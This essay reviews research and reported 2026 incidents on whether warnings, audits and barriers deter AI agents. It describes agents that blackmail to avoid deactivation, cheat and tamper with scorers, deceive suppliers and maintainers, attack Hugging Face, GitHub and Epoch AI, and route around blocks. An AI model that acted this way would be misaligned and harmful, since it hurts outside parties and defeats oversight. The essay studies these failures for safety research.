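Combining the answers from several runs reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If a model's squared bias is 0.2 and its variance is 0.6, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging eight runs cuts the variance to 0.075 and the error-incoherence to about 27%.

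This is less useful for an agent acting in the world, because people usually can't undo its actions and let it try again. A developer could still ask several copies to vote before an irreversible action. If each of five copies independently favours a harmful action 5% of the time, a majority would favour it only about 0.1% of the time. But if each copy favours it 60% of the time, a majority would favour it about 68% of the time. Voting would therefore make harmful actions less likely from erratic systems but more likely from consistently misaligned ones.

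### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an AI is dangerous. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would score almost 100% on error-incoherence while hardly ever making a mistake, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. This objection is correct, as the table of test passes also shows. Scattered errors are still less worrying than errors that all push in one direction, because they would make it harder for copies of a model to work together on a harmful plan, though one bad run might be enough for a single biological attack.

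According to the same critique, the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well in order to gain power later. A schemer that acted on its hidden goal during a test would add to its measured bias, but one that waited would answer correctly. If its few mistakes were ordinary slips, it would look harmless and incoherent. In their blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs tasks with a known right answer and can establish little about hidden or open-ended goals.

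They also assume that developers rewarded the right thing in training. If developers didn't, Hägele and colleagues expect that mistake to cause most of the models' errors as they improve, because the other sources of error shrink. An AI trained towards a badly chosen goal could therefore pursue it very consistently, which would at least make it a better candidate for deterrence.

Error-incoherence also groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, and repeating the warning just before the decision should help. Another may not know the defences exist because it never looked for that information. A third may have understood everything but resolved a conflict between its values differently on different runs. All three would raise the variance, but a reminder wouldn't help the third. Researchers could separate these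 cases by repeating failed runs with the warning moved to the end, or with a prompt to check for hazards first.

Partly in response to such criticism, the researchers narrowed their language. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* listed by ICLR, a machine learning conference, calls the measure "incoherence", whereas the revised abstract uses "error-incoherence". According to the revised version, the effect of model size depends on the experiment, though larger models are more incoherent in several settings. It still forecasts more broadly that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The finding about length supports the first part of that forecast, but the second part goes well beyond the evidence, since none of the tasks gave a model much opportunity to pursue a goal of its own.

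### Stable preferences on average

The 2025 paper *Utility Engineering* suggests that more capable models are more coherent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their choices between lotteries, in which each outcome had a stated probability, also came closer to maximizing expected utility.

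These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues because *Utility Engineering* combined repeated answers into an average preference, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measured the scatter around an average. Like the erratic systems described earlier, a model can have a stable preference for one option and still choose the other fairly often because its choices are noisy.

It is less clear that the average preferences come from the model rather than from how researchers ask the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the cultural values models appear to express shifted considerably with the format of the question. The irregular choices between sooner and later rewards reported in *Sparks of Rationality* also count against a single consistent set of utilities. A reasonable reading is that large models have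 real tendencies that show up when researchers average over many similar questions, but that a change of wording or setting can still override them.

### Breakdown in long tasks

A model can choose between hypothetical outcomes in seconds, but an attack might take weeks. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether models could act coherently for that long. An AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to order stock, set prices and keep track of deliveries. Each step is easy, but it is difficult to do thousands of them in a row.

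Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, it ended with less money than it started with. Every model failed in some runs, often after it misread a delivery date and assumed that stock had arrived. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up.

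Later models have kept going much better. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version of the simulation, which covers a full year, with about $8,000 on average. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, the model also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Making dishonesty unprofitable might well have stopped these lies, because they saved money, whereas the older model's call to the FBI served no purpose that a penalty could have affected. At least in this simulation, the gain in coherence made misconduct both more effective and easier to deter.

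### Varying answers and unstable goals

Whether defences deter an AI depends on how its behaviour changes when its prospects change. The experiments described here leave this question largely open because, apart from the hypothetical lotteries in *Utility Engineering*, they did not vary the odds of success.

Error-incoherence is not a reliable sign of whether a system can be deterred. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden action in 20 runs out of 100. The error is 0.20, of which 0.16 is variance, so both have an error-incoherence of 80%. Their developers then add a barrier that makes the action unlikely to succeed. One model now makes 2 attempts in 100, and the other still makes 20. The barrier has deterred the first model, but that model's error-incoherence has risen to 98% because its few remaining attempts are exceptions to its usual behaviour. A system fixated on its task might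 have an error-incoherence of zero and still not be deterred by the barrier, because it would try the forbidden action every time the honest route was closed.

An agent may also vary its behaviour to pursue a stable goal. A burglar who wants a household's silver is harder to catch if he chooses his nights by rolling dice than if he always comes on Tuesdays. If he learns that the owners have moved the silver to a bank, he will stay at home whatever the dice show.

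Such cases are hard to tell apart. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, the model switched between two answers on almost every run. They chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in their data. The model might have been close to indifferent, it might have had a preferential gap, or different runs might have reflected different goals.

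Researchers could test this by adapting Thornley's extra dollar and repeating the question with a small benefit attached to one answer. A nearly indifferent model should switch to that answer almost every time, while a model with a preferential gap should keep varying until the benefit becomes large. If the model's goals differ between runs, it should accept disconnection for no benefit in some runs and refuse it despite almost any benefit in others. That last pattern would indicate an internally conflicted system, which a threat of shutdown would deter only in some runs.

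## How AI agents respond to warnings, threats and barriers

A few teams have varied the consequences a language model would face for a harmful act, mostly by threatening it with discovery, and counted how often it still attempted the act. Other evidence comes from a series of control incidents in 2026, in which AI agents took significant actions that breached their task or oversight limits without anyone directing them to. These incidents had no control groups, but they involved real targets, and some of the agents repeatedly encountered warnings and barriers for days. In both kinds of evidence, researchers infer what an agent believed or weighed from its actions and written reasoning, which are not always consistent.

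### Threats of being caught

Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models would blackmail a decision-maker in a simulated workplace when faced with deactivation. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested whether the prospect of an audit would deter such behaviour. Three models received standing instructions that put the probability of an audit at 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose, and the models' reasoning increasingly took the figure into account. Since the size of the figure mattered, the mere mention of an audit can't explain the whole effect.

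A planner with fixed values would respond more abruptly. Suppose a model values blackmail at 40 and cooperating at 10, and loses 100 if discovered. If a is the chance of an audit, the model should blackmail whenever 40 − 100a exceeds 10, which means whenever a is below 30%. It would therefore blackmail every time at 10% and never at 50%. If blackmail instead declined gradually as audits became more likely, that would suggest noisy choices, or motives that differ between runs.

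Other versions of the prompt named who would suffer as a result, such as engineers who would lose their jobs or other instances of the agent that the company would deactivate. These warnings had no consistent effect. The models generally acknowledged the harm, so they had processed the warning, but they still prioritized self-preservation.

An audit deters by threatening punishment, whereas biological defences deter by denial, which means making an attack less likely to succeed. The experiment is good evidence that a stated risk can restrain some models, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a poor chance of success.

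A 95% chance of an audit is also easier to state in a prompt than to maintain in practice. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat AI misconduct as economists often treat crime, as a rational response to the expected gain and the risk of being caught. They argue that stronger penalties can deter a model but also weaken its auditor's incentive to keep checking. For example, if a model gains 10 by cheating unnoticed and loses 10 when an auditor catches it, it can expect no net gain from cheating if the auditor checks half the time. If the penalty rises to 90, checking one time in ten is enough. An auditor who has to pay for each check will probably check less, and the model may end up with little more reason to behave than before.

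In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm. Given an illegal insider tip and pressure to make money, the model often used the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. It made the illegal trade less often when the prompt described discovery as more likely.

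In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced their level of violence. Threats may have worked less well here than audits do because a leader who obeys an ultimatum loses the crisis, while a model that faces an audit can avoid the penalty by doing its job. S, the value of cooperating, is therefore much lower for the leader. The models were also playing a role, and may have imitated the many histories and novels about nuclear brinkmanship.

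### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began during tests at OpenAI in July. Tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. The task is impossible through the specified flaw for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

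*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

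The agents were trying to pass their tests and had already worked out the secret codes, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help the other agents. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes, which was the easier way to cheat. Because they believed the check existed, they tried something far more ambitious instead.

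Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. One accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

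Ethical objections changed what agents did in only a few cases. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request data, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. No agent alerted a human. Between three and six considered doing so but decided that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to report.

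The agents paid far more attention to what might happen to their own runs. When an experiment permanently ended one agent's run, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and the group became more cautious. Another agent was about to tamper with the scorer but stopped after weighing the risk. It estimated the chance of spoiling its own task at more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%, and expected the advantage to matter in less than 5% of cases. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others failed to find a connection between the company's systems and the tests. These decisions are close to the calculation assumed in the incentive argument, although they concern only a test score.

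Some agents nevertheless risked or ended their own runs so that the group could learn something. A few described this as altruistic, but many of the volunteers had little to lose because their budgets were nearly spent or they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with a large budget hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the others after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have contributed, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Whatever their motive, a threat to end their runs would have had little effect on these agents.

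Barriers delayed the agents more than they discouraged them. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which erased their messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and new agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some waited for access to return. By that day agents on the board had also resumed attacking one of OpenAI's own systems. However, all the central coordinators of the attack had stopped running on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so the lockout does not show how the full group would have reacted.

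The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but in the examples that Wijk and colleagues saw, this reasoning was "fairly myopic" and dealt only with whatever blocked the next step. The agents rarely discussed hiding from people. These findings are provisional, because the investigators had only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and suspect that it described the agents' motives too charitably.

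### A public challenge on GitHub

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent.

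That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, and it invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then substituted a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a fresh identity. The agent noticed and weighed the danger of being exposed, but it responded by finding new ways to hide what it was doing, where a cautious planner might have given up.

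AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete a hard task. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so those mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave live websites alone, so these runs don't show an agent defying an explicit ban.

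It is also unclear how much the agent understood about what it was doing. At one point it wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise. DHInsights notes that AISI saw only a summary of the agent's reasoning.

### Replaying the attacks with clearer warnings

Researchers can return a model to a chosen point in an incident, change the evidence it sees and test whether it acts differently. In September 2026, Anthropic did this for an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had released a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. A setup mistake had given the model internet access despite a prompt stating that it had none, and the model repeatedly wrote that everything it saw was simulated. With clearer signs that its targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but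 its behaviour hardly changed unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to read it as a sign that the system was real. During the incident, the model several times responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. A warning that the environment is real does little to deter an agent that checks only whether its next step will work. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies a model of human fraud to AI agents. In that model, people offend when they are under pressure to do so, have an opportunity, and can justify the act to themselves. The claim that everything was simulated may have been Mythos 5's justification.

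On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the GitHub incident. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often. In one Anthropic experiment, it continued the attack in 98% of runs after a warning that it was harming people, according to Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*.

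A plain statement about harm therefore failed to stop the model in the October tests, although unambiguous proof that the situation was real had stopped the same model in September. The two incidents differ, and a statement may be easier to explain away than proof. Replays also begin partway through a task, with a long record of earlier attempts already in the model's context, so the 98% figure shows how hard Mythos 5 is to stop once it has started an attack but is only weak evidence of how often it would start one.

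All these warnings concerned harm to other people, so they relied on what Carlsmith calls inhibition. Naming the victims of blackmail had no consistent effect either, so descriptions of harm seem to be a weak deterrent for some models. Mythos 5 received no warning that the attack would fail or that the model would suffer for it, so it is unclear whether a warning of failure would have worked better or worse.

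### Models that stopped

Other models responded to different information. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped attacking as soon as it realised it was on the real internet. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model continued in most replays.

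During tests in May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that it stopped once it had determined that the systems were outside the test.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to leave a task it had made impossible by accidentally breaking its own target. When it could not leave, it looked for other ways to finish and attacked an outside organisation's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning. A working exit would probably have prevented the attack, whereas a warning about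 third parties would have had to change the model's view of the whole situation.

Newer models seem to be easier to restrain. Anthropic built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. How an agent responds to a warning therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

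### Gemini agents and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested how Google's Gemini 4 Argon agents would handle an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website on 20 October, looking for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 36,411 requests to a decoy and 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees or as auditors who needed the data.

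Trajectory Labs found the activity in the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. They moved the tests to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and returned to the real site. Researchers blocked them and tightened the restrictions, but agents got round each new measure. From 26 October Epoch AI agreed to further tests with internet access, and the agents sent its real systems more than 65,000 requests. In a last set of tests with no network, agents tried to switch off a dummy control that appeared to block their connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

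These agents noticed the barriers and changed route, or sometimes target, instead of stopping. The barriers imposed almost no penalty on them. In the first three hours, they made about 200 requests a minute, or roughly five per agent. An agent that gets no credit for stopping and loses nothing when a request fails has no reason to stop trying. No request could succeed, because the answers didn't exist, but an agent couldn't tell from one failed request that the next would fail too.

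The result is weaker evidence about deterrence than it looks, because the researchers had told the agents to persist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the agents had a standing instruction never to stop and never to give up. Nobody told them to break in or impersonate anyone, but an agent that admitted defeat would have disobeyed its instructions. A fairer test would give some agents the same task but allow them to report that it was impossible. TecnoAndroid adds that Epoch AI did not independently confirm which model was involved, and that Trajectory Labs admitted failings, including running experiments without Epoch AI's consent.

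### Simulations and missing safeguards

A model that believes it is being tested can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In one condition of *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, the prompt described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell to about the level it showed when an audit was very likely. The Chinese model R1 improved somewhat, while Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. Sonnet 4 could therefore look safer in a test it recognised than it would be in use.

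Believing that its environment was simulated seems to have made it easier for Mythos 5 to justify an attack. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 likewise took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might behave better when the targets are real. Researchers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse, or always better, when they believe nobody is watching.

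The results from the blackmail and insider trading scenarios are also open to doubt because the stakes were invented. No one was going to deactivate the model or hold it responsible for the trade, and its response to the audit may partly reflect how such stories usually go. The GitHub and Hugging Face incidents avoid this problem because the agents' targets were real, even if the agents did not always treat them as real.

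The test conditions also made the incidents more likely. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic ran these hacking tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The software developer Simon Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents started attacking real targets in those conditions. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests involving Epoch AI, by contrast, ran with the protections built into Google's service switched on.

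These incidents don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found its four known incidents but no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so the rate among agents that had a chance is higher than four in 481 million, though nobody knows by how much.

### Persistent on the task, indifferent beyond it

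The agents in these incidents planned, divided up work and adapted when something failed, so their behavior was not random. More than nine in ten of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A model that ignores a warning in 98% of runs scores only 2% on error-incoherence.

The agents were poor long-term strategists, however. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days breaking into a well-known company and gave little consideration to how people would react. An AI that hoped to gain power later would have had good reason to avoid such an attack, which was likely to bring investigations and tighter controls. The agents are probably best described as fixated on their task and planning little further ahead than its completion.

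Working together gave the Hugging Face agents a longer horizon than any one of them had alone. Successive agents kept plans going by handing them on, even though a short-sighted agent might ignore a plan that will outlast its run. About ten hours after the message board began, its founder passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That agent then organised hundreds of others in projects that none of them could have completed alone.

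Agents were restrained mostly by consequences for their task or their own run. An audit reduced blackmail, and the risk of failing its own test stopped one agent from tampering with the scorer. Rules about scope and harm to strangers had much less effect, except on a few agents and on models such as Opus 4.7. Developers could try to use this by making misconduct count against an agent's score, but such a penalty encourages concealment unless the agent also thinks the check is hard to fool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already thought misconduct would count against their score, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of those they studied wanted to tamper with their own transcripts as a result.

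Biological defences would affect an agent like these if the defences made its plan look useless for the task. The agent might then give up, as the one that was about to tamper with the scorer did, or look for another route, as the Gemini agents did. None of the experiments varied the chance that a harmful act would succeed while keeping the penalty for discovery the same. The blackmail scenario could do this if it replaced the probability of an audit with the probability that the blackmail would work.

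## When an AI misjudges how strong the defences are

A poor chance of success can deter an AI only if the AI knows that its chance is poor. Even a patient, consistent planner that is averse to failure may attack if it overestimates that chance. In the running example, attacking has a higher expected value than cooperating when the chance of success, p, is above 0.25. Suppose defences have cut the real p to 0.05, but the AI believes it is 0.35. It expects 35 − 13 = 22 from attacking and 10 from cooperating, so it attacks. The attack has a 95% chance of failing, and its actual expected value is −14.

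An AI that plans rationally but attacks because it underestimates the defences would stop if it learned its real odds, unlike an erratic system, which might attack anyway. Better information could therefore deter it where more equipment would not.

The AI estimates p by combining the chance that it does its own part competently with the chance that the defences then fail. If the real chances are 0.5 and 0.1, p is 0.05, but an AI that puts them at 0.7 and 0.5 arrives at 0.35. The mistake about the defences matters more here, because an AI that knew they stopped nine in ten competent attacks would put p at 0.10 at most, however highly it rated its own skill, and would not attack. An AI that recognises strong defences can therefore be somewhat overconfident and still be deterred, though less so if it also overrates its skill at getting round them.

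### Overconfidence on ordinary tasks

Nobody has measured how well AI systems predict the success of an attack, but several teams have asked them to predict their success at programming. In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before trying it. The prompt warned them that misplaced confidence could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally more accurate, but overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

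The second experiment made failure expensive. Each model received nine job offers in a row. A job paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for faulty code. The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents an offer. Models saw the result of each job they accepted before deciding on the next. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

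The models chose sensibly given these estimates. Each tended to accept jobs when its confidence was above some level and decline them when it was below, and their choices fitted expected-utility maximisation with some aversion to risk. Because of that aversion, a modest fall in confidence made Sonnet 3.5 turn down many more jobs. This is encouraging for deterrence because it suggests a model's choices can follow its estimate of the odds. However, the stakes were a hypothetical dollar, the prompt told models to decline when unsure, and the models could not reason before answering.

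In the third experiment, agents repaired real software and updated their estimates after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned about the task. Models that reasoned before acting were no better than the others.

Newer agents still overestimate themselves. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models judge finished software repairs. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for estimates before agents began tasks on a computer's command line, using two sets of tasks. The gaps between average predicted and actual success were:

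| Model | When it gave the estimate | Overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the repair | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the repair | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the repair | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | Before starting | 13–15 |
| Tmax-9B (small) | Before starting | 22–24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | Before starting | 38–41 |

On one command-line task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

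An overestimate of 20 points would lift a real chance of 0.05 to the break-even point. Gaps this large might not persist when the odds are so poor, since the agents had a fair chance at many of these tasks. But on the harder set in *Blind Spots*, the models' estimates fell less than their success rates did, so the gap grew by 2 to 3 points.

Errors in an AI's estimates can also weaken deterrence even when they average out to zero. An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose one whose chances it has overestimated, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose an AI considers a plan worth trying if it estimates the chance of success at more than 25%. It compares twenty plans that each have a real chance of 5%, and there is a 2% risk for each plan that it wrongly puts the chance above 25%. If the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one plan looks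 worth trying.

Training can reduce overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent doing simulated household chores when its stated confidence matched the outcome. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it got no worse at the chores. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and found it harder to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Learning to predict success at chores may not carry over to attacks. If it did, it would also help an attacker choose when to act. Barkan and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks, where a failed action can lead to detection.

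### Defences the AI has not heard of or cannot check

A language model learns about the world mostly from text collected before a certain date. If a model is trained before anyone builds the defences that Snyder-Beattie proposes, its training data would describe them only as proposals, and it might plan as if they did not exist. An agent with internet access could look for newer information, but it would first have to suspect that what it had learned was out of date.

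Some models misread signs that time has passed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as evidence that its surroundings were simulated, and released its malicious package partly for that reason. A model could disbelieve a news report about new defences in the same way.

Biological defences are also hard to test. An agent can try many passwords on a computer and learn from each failed attempt, but it can't test in advance whether people will wear masks in a pandemic. It has to rely largely on what governments and companies publish, which it may not believe.

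The political scientist James Fearon described a similar problem between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each 10. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each expects 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know about their armies, but neither can trust what the other says, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and sometimes to hide weapons that work best as a surprise.

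A government has reason to announce a large stockpile of respirators whether or not it has one. An AI that understood this might discount the announcement, and then a real stockpile would deter it no better than a fictional one. Public drills and independent audits are harder to fake, but they could reveal which places the defences don't cover. A government might therefore publish its overall capacity and how fast it can distribute equipment, but not where the gaps are. Screening and detection may need more secrecy than respirators, which work much the same whether or not an attacker knows about them.

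### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An AI can know exactly how strong the real defences are and still attack because it thinks it is in a test. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that it is in a test where attempting the attack is worth 15, and a 10% chance that the situation is real and the attack is worth −14. The expected value of attacking is then 13.5 − 1.4 = 12.1, which is more than the 10 it would get from cooperating. Better defences would barely change this result, because they matter only if the situation is real, which the AI thinks is unlikely.

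Something like this happened in Anthropic's incidents. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes a company statement that its models had mostly acted on "a false belief about whether the environment was real". The belief was reasonable at first, given the models' instructions, but became less so as contrary evidence built up. At one point Mythos 5 concluded that publishing its package would be wrong, then persuaded itself again that its environment was not real.

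Robert Jervis documented this habit among statesmen in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), arguing that decision-makers fit new information to what they already believe and take ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Some of this is sensible, since nobody could act if every odd report overturned their views. But it means that a warning that seems plain to the sender may have no effect on the recipient. Developers add to the problem when they test models in realistic simulations, because a model that has met many false emergencies has some reason to doubt a real one.

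### One mistake in every copy

Human attackers with different experiences will misjudge a defence in different ways, and a sceptical colleague may talk an overconfident one out of a plan. Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share many false beliefs.

If 100 copies of an AI each have a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would be worthwhile, and their errors are independent, there will be two attacks on average and an 87% chance of at least one. If all the copies make the same judgement, there is a 98% chance of no attacks and a 2% chance of 100. The average is still two, but if each attack has an actual 5% chance of success, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly succeed. The attacks might also come at the same time, against defences built to handle only one.

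A second opinion from a different model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict the outcome of a repair before work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

High agreement doesn't prove that the models reason alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Models that nearly always predict success will agree nearly all the time, whatever their reasons. The cause hardly matters for deterrence, since all of them would overrate the same plan. Asking the models to look for faults reduced their agreement to 44% of tasks, and they were right on 38%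 of those. A misaligned AI might not look for faults in its own plans, although a careful one would have good reason to.

### How well people judge their chances

People make similar mistakes. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that inflated confidence helps explain why leaders start wars they go on to lose. In a war game he and his colleagues ran in 2006, players tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

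Overconfidence can also be an advantage. In a 2011 model by Johnson and James Fowler, it can spread through a population when the prize is large compared with the harm from fighting over it, because overconfident individuals claim things that cautious ones leave alone. Training might favour overconfidence in AI agents for a similar reason, if developers reward finished tasks and seldom penalise hopeless attempts. Agents do seem better at acting than at holding back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one to carry out and one to leave alone. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time.

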